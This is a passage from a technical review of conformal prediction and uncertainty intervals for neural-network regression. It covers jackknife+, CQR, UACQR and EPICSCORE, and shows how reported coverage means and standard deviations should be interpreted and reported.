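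A user with few calibration cases can widen the interval to be more certain of its coverage. With 100 cases, setting the width by the 99th smallest error instead of the 96th raises the chance of at least 95% coverage from 56% to 96%. If the errors are normally distributed, this makes the interval about a fifth wider.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

A better score can make coverage more even than a constant half-width does, but no method can guarantee useful pointwise coverage for every distribution of the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this result for nonatomic inputs, where no single input value has a positive probability. To guarantee 95% coverage at every input, a method would have to include each conceivable outcome, such as a patient weight of 5,000 kg, with a probability of at least 95% at every input.

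This is because there could be a second population identical to the real one, except that patients whose scans fall in a tiny region around x weigh 5,000 kg. If the region is small enough, a sample of 1,000 patients will almost certainly contain nobody from it. The data look the same in both populations, so the method must produce the same intervals. The interval at x must include 5,000 kg in the second population, so it must also include it in the real one. One method that satisfies the requirement ignores the data and returns the whole number line 95% of the time and nothing otherwise.

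The argument fails when inputs take only a few values, because the data will then contain many cases with each value. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version for groups, such as age bands, in which the analyst calibrates each group separately so that the average-coverage guarantee holds within each. Every group then needs its own calibration cases. At the 95% level, a group with fewer than 19 gets infinite intervals, and a group with 100 has the spread of 2.1 points shown in the table.

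### Training and calibrating on the same data

Split conformal prediction often holds back half the data for calibration. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* that a small training set gives a poor fit and wide intervals, while a small calibration set makes the width vary a lot from one split to another.

The jackknife, an older method, avoids the split by training n networks, each without one of the n cases. The error of each network on the case it did not see is a fair sample of prediction errors, and their 95th percentile gives the half-width around a network trained on all the data. But nothing ensures that the network trained on all the data behaves like the others. The jackknife+ therefore uses the predictions of the n networks for the new case as well. Write f̂₋ᵢ for the network trained without case i, and Rᵢ for its absolute error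 on that case. The ends of the interval are

- lower end: the value of rank α(n + 1), rounded down, among the n numbers f̂₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ
- upper end: the value of rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, among the n numbers f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ

The jackknife and jackknife+ give nearly the same intervals when leaving out one case hardly changes the prediction. Barber and colleagues compared them on linear regressions with 100 cases, between 5 and 200 inputs, and a nominal level of 90%. When there were about as many inputs as cases, the fit was very unstable and the jackknife's coverage fell to around 50%. The jackknife+'s coverage stayed at about 90%, with intervals only slightly wider.

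The jackknife+ guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − 2α, which is only 90% for an interval with a nominal level of 95%. The factor of two comes from a proof that treats the n training cases and the new case as players in a tournament. For each pair, a network is trained without either case, and the case with the larger error wins. A case is called strange if it wins at least a share 1 − α of its contests, and the new outcome can fall outside the interval only if the new case is strange. On average, strange cases lose at least half of their contests with one another, but each loses at most about α(n + 1) contests in total, so there can be no more than about 2α(n + 1) strange cases. The new case is as likely as any other to be strange, so the miss rate is at most 2α.

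Barber and colleagues also constructed an artificial example in which the jackknife+'s coverage falls to nearly 1 − 2α, and another in which the ordinary jackknife never covers. In practice, the jackknife+ usually covers at a rate close to 1 − α. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that the jackknife+ guarantee approaches 1 − α as the data grow if the training algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one case barely changes the predictions. A more cautious variant, which uses the lowest and highest of the n predictions, guarantees 1 − α, but its intervals are generally too wide.

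Training n networks is rarely practical, and there are several cheaper substitutes:

- CV+ divides the data into K parts and trains K networks, each without one part. With 1,000 cases, ten parts and a nominal level of 95%, the guarantee is 88.2%.
- *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) applies the idea to a bootstrap ensemble that the analyst has already trained. The networks whose bootstrap samples happened to leave out case i take the place of f̂₋ᵢ, much as in Heskes's method.
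- *Fast, Distribution-free Predictive Inference for Neural Networks with Coverage Guarantees* (2023) starts from a single network, trained with enough added noise that no one case can influence it much. Approximate updates from that starting point replace the n separate trainings.

Khaki and Nettleton (2020), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Neural Networks Using Cross Validation*, used a simpler method. They also left out each part of the data in turn and trained a network on the rest, but they pooled the errors on the left-out parts and added the 5th and 95th percentiles of those errors to the prediction to get a 90% interval. They simulated 50 data sets for each of the 27 combinations of three mean functions, three kinds of noise and three sample sizes (500, 2,500 and 5,000).

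In Khaki and Nettleton's box plots, coverage was closer to 90% with five or ten parts than with two parts or split conformal prediction, both of which tended to cover too often in small samples. All the methods settled near 90% as the sample grew. Five or ten parts also gave narrower intervals than split conformal prediction, most clearly with 500 cases, and ten parts did no better than five.

Khaki and Nettleton attribute the excess coverage to training on half the data, which makes the errors larger. This explains the excess only if the interval is centered on the prediction of a better network than the one that made the errors. In standard split conformal prediction, the same network produces both the prediction and the errors, and with 250 calibration cases average coverage can exceed 90% by at most 0.4 points.

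On ten public data sets, with 252 to 9,568 cases, the five-part version had higher average coverage than split conformal prediction on all but one. Its coverage was still below 90% on some. Unlike CV+, the method has no coverage guarantee. It also takes percentiles without the n + 1 correction, and leaving that out lowers coverage by about one point when there are 100 errors.

### Letting the width follow the input

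The rank argument works for any score, so the analyst can choose one that makes intervals wider for harder cases. If a network predicts a noise variance as well as a mean, the natural score is the absolute error divided by the predicted standard deviation σ̂(x), and the interval is f̂(x) ± qσ̂(x). This is equivalent to multiplying every predicted variance by the same factor. If q is 2.35 at the 95% level, the variances were too small by a factor of (2.35/1.96)², or 1.44. Keren, Cummins and Schuller (2018), in *Calibrated Prediction Intervals for Neural Network Regressors*, made a similar one-number correction to networks that output a probability for each of 10, 30 or 60 ranges of the outcome. Before the correction, coverage was up to 22 points away from the nominal level. Afterwards it was within 1 point on two image tasks but up to 7 points off on two audio tasks. Keren and colleagues explain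 the remaining error by saying that a correction chosen on validation cases does not carry over perfectly to test cases.

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) corrects the intervals of a network that outputs their lower and upper ends. Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced it in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). The score for an outcome y is the larger of (lower end − y) and (y − upper end), which is positive if y is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. The analyst takes q from the calibration scores as before, then subtracts it from every lower end and adds it to every upper end. If the network gives a patient 70 to 88 kg and q is 1.5 kg, the corrected interval is 68.5 to 89.5 kg. If the network's intervals were too wide, q is negative and they shrink.

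Kivaranovic and colleagues proposed a related method at about the same time. Their network has three outputs, a lower end l, a median m and an upper end u, and its last layer forces them into that order so that the ends cannot cross. The score is the factor by which the interval must stretch about the median to reach the outcome:

c = max( (m − y)/(m − l), (y − m)/(u − m) )

If the network outputs 72, 80 and 90 kg for a held-out patient who weighs 93 kg, the interval must stretch from the middle output by a factor c of 13/10 = 1.3 to reach the true weight. Stretching every interval by the conformal quantile of the held-out factors gives average coverage of at least 1 − α. If that quantile were 1.2, this patient's interval would become 70.4 to 92 kg. Unlike CQR, the method adds more to wider intervals.

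Kivaranovic and colleagues tested a quantile network with and without calibration on simulated data with 100 inputs, of which five mattered, and noise that grew with those five. They used 75,000 cases for training, 25,000 for calibration and 20,000 for testing. Without calibration, the network's intervals covered less than 90% of cases across the whole input range. After calibration, coverage was close to 90% over most of the range, and the intervals were too wide only where there were few cases. Constant-width conformal intervals covered too often where the noise was small and too rarely where it was large. On data for bike rentals, road traffic, house prices and patient age predicted from hand X-rays, the network also undercovered before calibration, and its average coverage was very close to 90% afterward.

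Held-out data can also guarantee training-conditional coverage with high probability. The analyst trains K networks with nominal levels from, for example, 90% to 99%, and picks the one with the narrowest intervals among those that cover at least 90% of n held-out cases. The probability that its true coverage is more than ε below 90% is at most K exp(−2ε²n). With ten networks, this bound requires about 6,600 held-out cases for 95% confidence that coverage is at least 88%. The bound is cautious. For one network with conformal calibration, the Beta distribution gives the same assurance with about 600 cases.

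### UACQR: wider where the estimates disagree

CQR adds the same amount to every interval, although a quantile network's errors vary in size across inputs. Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, argue that the correction should be largest where the network has estimated the quantiles badly, which usually means where data are scarce. Some earlier variants of CQR scale the correction by the width of the interval, as Kivaranovic and colleagues do in effect. Rossellini and colleagues object that a wide interval is a sign of noise, which the two quantiles already account for. For example, a small group of patients may have narrow intervals because their outcomes are similar, yet be the group for which the network's quantile estimates are least reliable.

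Their method, UACQR (uncertainty-aware CQR), starts from B estimates of each end of the interval. These may come from networks trained on different subsets of the data or from different random starts. There are two ways to use them:

- UACQR-S calculates the standard deviation of the B estimates at x, separately for each end, and moves each end outward by t times its standard deviation.
- UACQR-P sorts the B estimates at x. It uses the t-th largest of the lower ends and the t-th smallest of the upper ends, so a larger t gives a wider interval.

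In both cases, t is the smallest value for which the intervals contain at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n calibration outcomes. If t is 1.2 in UACQR-S, an upper end with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg moves by 0.6 kg, and one with a standard deviation of 3 kg moves by 3.6 kg. Both versions keep the guarantee of average coverage because t is still a single number chosen on the calibration set, and the intervals widen as t increases.

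Training B networks takes a lot of compute, so Rossellini and colleagues also take the estimates from a single network after each epoch. They reason that networks tend to fit easy regions early and hard regions late, so predictions that keep changing suggest a hard region. The spread between epochs is usually much smaller than the model variance, as the earlier worked example showed, but that matters less here because calibration sets the overall size of the intervals, and only the relative spread at different inputs has to be right.

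The simulation has a single input x between 0 and 1, with only about 5% of cases below 0.1. The mean outcome is sin(x⁻³), which oscillates faster as x approaches 0, and the standard deviation of the noise is x². Near 0 there is almost no noise, but the curve is nearly impossible to learn. Rossellini and colleagues ran 150 trials with 100 cases each and a nominal level of 90%, using the spread over 999 epochs. All the methods had average coverage of at least 90%, but CQR and the variant that scales by width severely undercovered near 0, and their averages held up only because their intervals were too wide elsewhere. Both versions of UACQR had coverage close to 90% across the range.

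The training settings in the test, including 1,000 epochs and batches of two cases, favor UACQR. Rossellini and colleagues chose them to encourage overfitting, because conformal corrections matter little when the quantiles are already good. They also say the method suits models with high variance and low bias. In the oscillating example of Jiménez and colleagues, the networks made similar predictions where they were wrong, so UACQR would have had no basis for widening the intervals there.

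They caution that estimates from later epochs are likely to be better than those from earlier ones. UACQR-S can allow for this by using the final network for the interval's ends and the epochs only for the spread. UACQR-P treats all epochs alike, so in principle it should work less well with them. It still did better than UACQR-S in their tests on real data, though they tuned the settings extensively and always trained for at least 100 epochs. The table gives the average interval score over 20 runs with neural networks at the 90% level, where lower is better.

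| Data set | UACQR-P | UACQR-S | CQR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bike rentals | 1.204 | 1.301 | 1.322 |
| Protein structure | 2.020 | 2.073 | 2.076 |
| Blood cell counts (images) | 1.291 | 1.293 | 1.265 |
| Community crime | 2.372 | 2.546 | 2.573 |
| Concrete strength | 1.832 | 1.832 | 1.839 |
| Forest cover (images) | 2.639 | 2.731 | 2.815 |
| House prices | 0.834 | 0.918 | 0.927 |
| Year of photograph (images) | 2.062 | 2.037 | 1.954 |
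| STAR test scores | 0.240 | 0.245 | 0.250 |

UACQR-P and UACQR-S both scored better than CQR on the same seven of the nine data sets, by up to 10% and 3% respectively. These scores do not measure pointwise coverage, which cannot be observed on real data, so the evidence that UACQR evens out coverage comes from the simulation.

### EPICSCORE: modeling the errors themselves

Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, extend the idea to any score. Their method, EPICSCORE, works as follows:

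1. Train the network, choose a score such as the absolute error, and divide the calibration set into two parts.
2. On one part, fit a Bayesian model that predicts the distribution of the score at each input. Such a model averages over many plausible versions of itself, so its predicted distribution should spread out where it has seen few cases.
3. On the other part, convert each score into its percentile within the predicted distribution for that input, and take the conformal quantile of these percentiles.
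4. For a new case, look up the same percentile in the predicted distribution of its score.

If the conformal quantile is 0.92, the half-width of each interval is the predicted 92nd percentile of the error, which might be 7 kg for a common kind of scan and 14 kg for a rare one. Average coverage is guaranteed, but it varies more from one calibration set to another because only half of the calibration cases set the final quantile. Cabezas and colleagues prove that pointwise coverage approaches the nominal level as the calibration set grows, if the Bayesian model converges to the true distribution of the score at every input. That assumption rules out the hidden region of 5,000 kg patients, so the proof is consistent with the impossibility result.

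The EPICSCORE experiments used 13 data sets with 50 random splits each, at the 90% level. The table gives the average interval scores on five of these data sets, with a neural network as the base model. The EPICSCORE version shown uses a second network with dropout to predict the distribution of the errors. "Scaled" intervals are proportional to a predicted error size, and "grouped" intervals have a separate width for each band of estimated variance.

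| Data set | Constant width | Scaled | Grouped | EPICSCORE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House prices (× 100,000) | 7.57 | 5.86 | 5.71 | 5.55 |
| Medical expenditure (MEPS 19) | 109.8 | 92.4 | 79.2 | 75.1 |
| Superconductivity | 68.2 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.4 |
| Protein structure | 19.4 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 17.7 |
| STAR test scores | 1,053 | 1,295 | 1,093 | 1,064 |

EPICSCORE scored better than constant-width intervals on 12 of the 13 data sets. Much of the gain comes from letting the width vary, since simpler methods that do this get most of the gain on the house price and superconductivity data.

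Cabezas and colleagues also tested UACQR, and their results conflict with those of Rossellini and colleagues. UACQR-P had a worse score than plain CQR on all 13 data sets, including house prices, where it scored 11.4 against 8.4. Their base model was different, a sequence of 1,000 decision trees with each tree's correction scaled down to a thousandth. Such a model is probably underfitted, with high bias and low variance, and Rossellini and colleagues had warned that their method suits models with low bias and high variance. The comparison still shows that widening intervals where estimates disagree can make the intervals worse if the disagreement is a poor guide to the error.

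### Poor networks and wide intervals

Critics of conformal prediction object that its coverage guarantee does not make the intervals useful, since a poor network gets valid but wide ones. Angelopoulos and Bates agree, and note that even a score made of random noise gives the stated coverage. In linear simulations by Barber and colleagues, for example, split conformal prediction trained on 50 of the 100 cases, so its fit was least stable with about 50 inputs. Coverage stayed at 90% there, but the intervals became much wider.

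The usual defense of wide intervals is that they accurately reflect the network's errors. For a given network, a much narrower constant-width interval would cover fewer outcomes than claimed, so narrowing the intervals requires a better network or a better score. This defense is weaker when the network predicts poorly for only some inputs, because a constant width then makes the intervals too wide where it predicts well.

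A method with shorter intervals, as Sun and Liang claim for Post-StoNet, can also be combined with calibration. An analyst could divide Post-StoNet's errors on held-out cases by its predicted standard deviations and use the results as scores. The intervals would still vary in width and would gain the guarantee of average coverage, but the analyst would have to set aside cases that played no part in fitting or tuning.

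## What a reported mean coverage and its standard deviation show

Held-out calibration guarantees average coverage, but researchers disagree about whether that is enough. It may be enough for an insurer that pays for every miss, because the insurer cares about the total number of misses. A patient needs pointwise coverage, meaning that the interval covers at the stated rate for cases with the same inputs. Wu and Politis (2024) adopt this standard in *Deep Limit Model-free Prediction in Regression*. The textbook interval for linear regression meets it exactly when the errors are normal, but fails even with unlimited data when they are not. No method can guarantee useful pointwise coverage without assumptions, so claims about neural networks depend mostly on tests, and the usual result is a mean coverage with a standard deviation.

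### The grid of hits and misses

In a simulation, researchers choose the true function and the noise, so they can generate as much data as they like. A typical coverage test has three steps:

1. Draw R training sets of the same size and train a network on each.
2. Choose M test inputs.
3. For every network and every test input, compute the interval and record a hit if it contains the outcome and a miss if it does not.

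The result is a grid with R rows and M columns. This small example has four training sets and five test patients.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 5 | Row mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training set 1 | hit | hit | miss | hit | hit | 80% |
| Training set 2 | hit | hit | miss | hit | hit | 80% |
| Training set 3 | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | 100% |
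| Training set 4 | hit | miss | miss | hit | hit | 60% |
| Column mean | 100% | 75% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

A row mean is the coverage of one trained network, so it estimates training-conditional coverage. A column mean is the share of networks whose interval contained one patient's outcome. The grand mean, 80% here, estimates average coverage. The same grand mean could come from misses scattered evenly over the grid, from a few networks with low coverage, or from a few patients whose outcomes fall outside nearly every network's interval.

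A column mean estimates pointwise coverage if the researchers draw a new outcome for every cell. If they keep one outcome per test input for all R networks, it estimates how often the intervals contain that particular outcome. For example, if patient 3 weighs three noise standard deviations more than the average patient with the same scan, nearly every network's interval will miss that weight, however good the intervals are. If patient 1's weight is close to the average for patients with the same scan as patient 1, nearly every network's interval will contain it.

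Fixed outcomes therefore push the column means towards 0% or 100%. For example, suppose the noise is normal with variance σ², the model variance is 0.2σ², and the intervals are wide enough to allow for both, so that pointwise coverage is 95% everywhere. If an outcome is σ from the true mean, 99% of networks produce an interval that contains it. This share falls to 63% for an outcome 2σ away and 3% for one 3σ away. Over many test inputs, the column means have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, even though the intervals are as good as they could be. A smaller model variance makes the standard deviation larger, up to a limit of 21.8 points.

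### Sampling error

Count a hit as 1 and a miss as 0. If the probability of a hit is p, the variance of one result is p(1 − p), and the mean of M independent results has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/M)

With p = 0.95, this is about 1 point for 500 test cases and 3.9 points for 31. Test sets of 31 occur in a widely used benchmark that Hernández-Lobato and Adams introduced in 2015. As Sluijterman and colleagues describe it, researchers train on 90% of each of ten public data sets, test on the rest, and repeat this 20 times. The smallest data set, on sailing yachts, has 308 cases, which leaves 31 for testing. One miss changes coverage by 3.2 points, so the closest possible results to 95% are 93.5% and 96.8%. The 20 repetitions give about 620 test results, but these come from at most 308 different outcomes, so they are less informative than 620 independent ones.

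Measuring coverage to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 independent test cases. For conformal intervals with 500 calibration cases and 500 test cases, each set contributes a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

The same formula applies to a column, with R in place of M. Even if every test input has the same true rate of hits, column means from 100 training sets have a standard deviation of 2.4 points when p is 0.938. If the true rates differ, the spread is larger:

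variance of column means ≈ p(1 − p)/R + (1 − 1/R) × variance of the true rates

The first term is a lower bound. The formula relies on hits in different columns being close to independent. They would not be if some networks hit in almost every column and others in almost none, but the noise in individual outcomes makes that unlikely for prediction intervals.

### The K-StoNet figures

The main evidence for epoch averaging is Sun and Liang's K-StoNet test, which used 100 training sets and one set of 500 test cases. Mean coverage was 93.812% with a standard deviation of 0.781%. With averaged endpoints, the mean was 94.026% and the standard deviation 0.771%. If 0.781% is the spread of coverage across the 500 test points, which is the obvious interpretation, nearly every point had coverage between 92% and 95.5%, which would be impressively even.

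That cannot be right, because the floor for 100 training sets is 2.4 points, three times the reported figure. Chance can't explain the difference, since a standard deviation calculated from 500 values is typically off by only about 3%. Hits would have to be so dependent that coverage varied by 23 points from one network to another, which would mean that nearly every network either always hit or always missed.

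Two interpretations remain, and Sun and Liang do not specify which they meant.

The first is that 0.781% is the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation of the column means divided by √500. The column means would then have a standard deviation of 0.781 × √500, or 17.5 points. Sun and Liang use "standard deviation" this way elsewhere in the paper, where a table of network results has "the standard deviation of the average" in parentheses. The 17.5 points is close to the 15 points that fixed outcomes gave with perfect intervals, and the single test set suggests that the outcomes were fixed.

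The second interpretation is that 0.781% is the standard deviation of the row means across training sets. This also requires fixed outcomes, because if each network had faced new outcomes, sampling error alone would have given the row means a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Fixed outcomes make the rows more alike because every network faces the same easy and hard cases. Without other sources of variation, the variance of a row mean is the average of q(1 − q) divided by 500, where q is the true rate for a column. The average of q(1 − q) equals p(1 − p) minus the variance of q. The column rates must therefore have a standard deviation of at least about 17 points to make the row spread as small as 0.781 points, unless hits at different test points tended to offset one another.

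So the spread across test points was probably about 17 percentage points under either interpretation. Most or all of it could come from fixed outcomes, and the figures do not show how much pointwise coverage varied.

The mean coverage is less precise than a grid of 50,000 results might suggest. Its standard error is 0.78 points, about what 950 independent results would give, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 92.3% to 95.3%. The shortfall of 1.2 points from the nominal level may therefore be partly or wholly due to which 500 outcomes Sun and Liang happened to draw. More test cases would have made the mean more precise, but more training sets would not have helped much.

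The gain from epoch averaging is 0.214 points, or 107 extra hits in 50,000. It should be compared with the standard error of the difference, calculated from the change in each column, which Sun and Liang do not report. The standard error of 0.78 is the wrong comparison because the same networks and test cases appear on both sides, so most of the luck in the test outcomes cancels out.

If the standard deviations measure variation between training sets, each mean has a standard error of about 0.08 points for this test set, and the gain is about twice the standard error of the difference between two independent means. A paired comparison would probably make the gain clearer. If the reported values are instead standard errors, even this rough test isn't possible from the published figures. The gain is probably real, since it is in the expected direction and about the expected size, but there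 isn't enough published information to confirm it.

### The Post-StoNet figures

The 2025 paper by Sun and Liang also used 100 training sets and 500 test points, but its standard deviations were nearly three times as large. The table compares them with the floor for each mean coverage.

| Simulated network | Artificial noise | Mean coverage | Reported standard deviation | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
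| One hidden layer | smallest | 94.77% | 2.16 points | 2.23 points |
| One hidden layer | middle | 94.50% | 2.16 points | 2.28 points |
| One hidden layer | largest | 94.31% | 2.20 points | 2.32 points |
| Two hidden layers | smallest | 94.64% | 2.19 points | 2.25 points |
| Two hidden layers | middle | 94.40% | 2.26 points | 2.30 points |
| Two hidden layers | largest | 94.30% | 2.29 points | 2.32 points |

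All six are 1% to 5% below the floor, which is within or close to the range of chance. Column means would look like this if Sun and Liang drew new outcomes for each training set and coverage was nearly the same at every test point. A true spread of one point would have raised the standard deviation by about 9%.

But the paper describes only one set of 500 test cases. If its outcomes were fixed, the column means would vary by closer to 15 points, and the reported figures would have to be the variation in coverage between networks. That variation would be about twice what 500 test cases would produce by chance. The close match with the floor in all six settings favors the first explanation.

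The two papers probably report different quantities, so either way, Post-StoNet's larger standard deviations don't show that its coverage is less even than K-StoNet's. The noise in the Post-StoNet simulation also had the same variance everywhere, which is the easiest case for an interval with a constant residual term, so even a clear result would apply only to that case.

### Good averages from bad intervals

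Sluijterman and colleagues argue that a mean coverage close to the nominal level can hide large errors in both directions. In one of their examples, the noise is unequal, as it is for the two groups of patients. The true function is zero everywhere and the network predicts it almost perfectly, but a constant noise estimate is correct only on average. The resulting 68% intervals contain 65% of the outcomes, so their coverage looks about right.

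Tuning can also produce a good mean coverage. Sluijterman and colleagues note that adjusting the two settings of Monte Carlo dropout, the share of units switched off and the noise variance, can bring coverage on the training data to almost any level. If the test data resemble the training data, test coverage will look good too.

Their remedy is the kind of simulation they later used for bootstrapped deep ensembles, which measures coverage separately at each input. Because the true mean f(x) and the noise standard deviation σ(x) are known, there is no need to draw an outcome and record a hit or miss. With normal noise, an interval from L to U contains a new outcome with probability

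Φ((U − f(x))/σ(x)) − Φ((L − f(x))/σ(x))

The average of these probabilities over the training sets is the coverage at x. This removes most of the sampling error. In the earlier example with a model variance of 0.2σ², the standard error of a column mean over 100 training sets falls from 2.2 points to about 0.3.

They summarize the results in the same average squared difference from the nominal level as in the ensemble comparison, which they call a Brier score. It equals

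(mean coverage − nominal level)² + variance of coverage across inputs

An ordinary coverage count reflects only the first term.

Sluijterman and colleagues compared dropout with a bootstrap of 50 networks, based on Heskes's method, on data with a single input between −0.5 and 0.5. With constant noise, both methods had coverage close to the nominal 80% and 90% in all 100 simulations, and the prediction intervals were accurate at most inputs. The confidence intervals, however, contained the true mean in every simulation at some inputs and almost never at others. These errors matter to a physicist who wants the underlying function, or to anyone who uses the model variance to flag unfamiliar inputs. Someone who needs only prediction intervals could have relied on the average coverage here.

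When the noise standard deviation was 0.1 + x², average coverage was misleading for prediction intervals too. The bootstrap's 90% intervals covered 86% of outcomes and dropout's covered 83%, so an ordinary test would favor the bootstrap. But dropout had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.005 against 0.011. By the formula above, the standard deviation of coverage across inputs was nearly 10 points for the bootstrap and at most about 4 for dropout. Dropout's intervals were too narrow almost everywhere, so a single correction factor from a calibration set could largely fix them, but no single factor could fix the bootstrap's.

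In another simulation, training data were scarce in the middle of the range. Dropout's 80% intervals covered 83.1% of outcomes and the bootstrap's covered 86.8%, so dropout's coverage was again closer to 80%. But dropout's confidence intervals were narrowest where data were scarce and widest where data were plentiful, the opposite of what they should be. The bootstrap's confidence intervals were correctly wider where data were scarce.

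The last test simulated Boston house prices, with a random forest as the true function. Average coverage of the 80% intervals was slightly above 80% in most simulations, but at almost every input the intervals were too wide or too narrow. The Brier scores were 0.034 for the bootstrap and 0.029 for dropout, which correspond to typical coverage errors of 18 and 17 percentage points.

The weakness of this approach is its artificial ground truth, a forest of 100 trees, each at most three splits deep, with normal noise added. Real prices may follow a smoother function and have heavier tails, so the methods could rank differently on real data. Simulations can show that a method can have large errors despite a good average, but they can't measure how large those errors are on a real data set.

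### When each input has only one outcome

Real data usually provide one outcome for each input, so the grid has only one row, or a few rows from different splits of the same data. Evaluators cannot calculate column means, so they pool cases that have something in common.

The simplest substitute is coverage by group, such as age band or sex. Researchers can also group cases by interval width to see whether the narrow intervals are too narrow, unless the method gives every interval the same width. Small groups bring back the problem of sampling error. If 500 test cases fall into ten equal groups, each group's coverage has a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and the worst group will typically have coverage of about 90% even if the true coverage is 95% in all ten. Researchers who search for a bad group after seeing the results will nearly always find one. In large groups, errors can cancel out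 just as they do in the overall average.

*CREDO* (2026) also reports coverage on outliers, test cases that an algorithm has marked as unusual. Model variance should matter most for these cases, but the result depends on how the algorithm defines an outlier, and outliers are rare.

An evaluator can also train a second model to predict which cases will be misses, which avoids having to choose groups. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, compare this classifier with a rule that always predicts the target coverage. If the classifier predicts hits and misses better than the rule, coverage must depend on the input. Suppose that 95% intervals cover 100% of one half of the patients and 90% of the other half. Always predicting 0.95 gives an average squared error of 0.0475, while a classifier that has learned the two rates gives 0.045.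 The difference, 0.0025, is the square of 0.05, the distance between each group's coverage and 95%. With squared error, this difference is the same quantity as Sluijterman and colleagues' Brier score, estimated without repeated outcomes.

Braun and colleagues found that modern classifiers detect uneven coverage much more often than the simple groupings behind older measures. Finding no unevenness is weaker evidence than finding some, because a better classifier or more test data might have detected it.

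*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) uses a similar model to estimate coverage at each test case. It then reports the share of cases with estimated coverage below the target and their average shortfall, and the share above the target and their average excess. If coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, random errors in the estimates would still put roughly half of the cases below 95%, so only the size of the shortfall would show that there was no problem.

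CREDO uses an interval score as a proxy for pointwise coverage because the expected score is lowest when the ends of the interval match the true percentiles at each input. For the two groups of patients with noise standard deviations of 3 kg and 6 kg, an interval of ±9.87 kg for everybody has 95% coverage on average, and so do separate intervals of ±5.88 kg for the first group and ±11.76 kg for the second. The separate intervals also have 95% coverage within each group, and their expected score is lower, at 21.0 compared with 24.8.

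But the score also improves when predictions are more accurate. If another network's errors were a fifth smaller in both groups, and its constant interval width were scaled down to match, its score would be 19.8. That is better than the score of the intervals with perfectly even coverage, although this network's coverage would be as uneven as that of the ±9.87 kg interval. Interval scores are good for choosing between methods but do not show whether coverage is even.

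### Fertility forecasts and cloud droplets

The national fertility forecasts in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* show how much an average can leave out on real data. The paper tests forecasts from 1995, 2000 and 2006 over the following 15 years for 144 populations, so each population contributes up to 45 observations.

If each of the neural network's 95% intervals had an independent 95% chance of containing the true value, only about 10% of populations would have no misses and fewer than one in 1,000 would have coverage below 80%. The actual shares were 57% and 6%, so the misses cluster. A forecast that goes wrong tends to stay wrong for years, and neighboring countries often change direction together. Clustering widens the spread in coverage even if every population has the same 95% chance of a hit in any given year, so the spread alone does not prove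 that the intervals were worse for some kinds of country.

Coverage by group gives clearer evidence. The 80% intervals from the United Nations' Bayesian model, which the researchers ran for comparison, covered close to 80% of observations overall. But in populations that started with between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman, 19.6% of observations fell below the intervals, instead of the intended 10%. Coverage for these populations dropped to about 63% in the last five years of the forecasts, because the model consistently expected fertility to recover in places where it kept falling.

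An overall measure may respond little to this kind of failure. In the same comparison, a regression model's 80% intervals for populations below 1.5 births per woman covered 79.6% of observations in years 11 to 15 with smoothing across forecast years, and 61.8% without it. The overall validation loss differed by only 0.6%. Average interval scores can also mislead. For the 95% intervals in this group, the regression had a better average score than the neural network, but the network scored better in 80% of the populations. A few large misses in Hong Kong and Macao dominated the network's average.

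*Uncertainty Quantification for Reduced-Order Surrogate Models Applied to Cloud Microphysics* (Katona, de Jong and Gunawardena, 2025) treats the model's outputs as the groups. The model forecasts how cloud droplets merge into rain. A network compresses the amounts of water in 64 droplet sizes into three numbers, adds the total mass as a fourth, and calculates how the four change. A second network converts them back into amounts of water by droplet size. Katona and colleagues computed conformal intervals separately for each output at each of 61 times and tested them on 124 samples. The table gives the mean, standard deviation and median coverage of the 95% intervals over all outputs and times.

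| Forecast quantity | Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Droplet sizes | Split conformal | 92.8% | 3.6 points | 92.7% |
| Droplet sizes | CV+ | 95.2% | 2.4 points | 95.2% |
| Four compressed values | Split conformal | 92.1% | 12.2 points | 94.4% |
| Four compressed values | CV+ | 95.7% | 12.7 points | 97.6% |

With 124 test samples, sampling error alone gives a standard deviation of about 2 points, which accounts for most of the spread in the second row but not for the 12 to 13 points in the last two rows. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a spread that large around the CV+ mean of 95.7% means that some outputs at some times had very low coverage, even though the mean is close to the target.

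Katona and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in how well the model forecasts the compressed values at different times. Complete failures at a few times would also explain it. If coverage were zero at one of the 61 times and about 98% at the others, the standard deviation would be about 12 points. It would be nearly the same at every nominal level, and the reported values are between 11.8 and 13.0 points at 90%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The failure could be at the starting time, where the forecast and the true value may coincide. The interval would then have almost no width, and a rounding error could make it miss the true value. A plot of coverage against time would show which explanation is correct.

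### What a coverage report should include

Most of these ambiguities would disappear if a simulation study reported the following:

1. The number of training sets and test points, and whether each network faced new outcomes.
2. The mean coverage, with a standard error that allows for both the spread between test points and the spread between training sets. Treating every cell of the grid as independent makes the error look too small.
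3. The standard deviation of the column means, labeled as such, next to the floor √(p(1 − p)/R), together with the lowest few percent of the column means. A standard deviation can't distinguish slight unevenness everywhere from complete failure in a few places.
4. The standard deviation of the row means, which shows how much the result depends on the one training set that a user will have.
5. For a comparison of two methods, the difference in coverage and its standard error, calculated on the same networks and test cases.

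Studies on real data can report the number of distinct test cases, coverage and case counts in groups chosen beforehand, and the average width and interval score, but they can't report column means.

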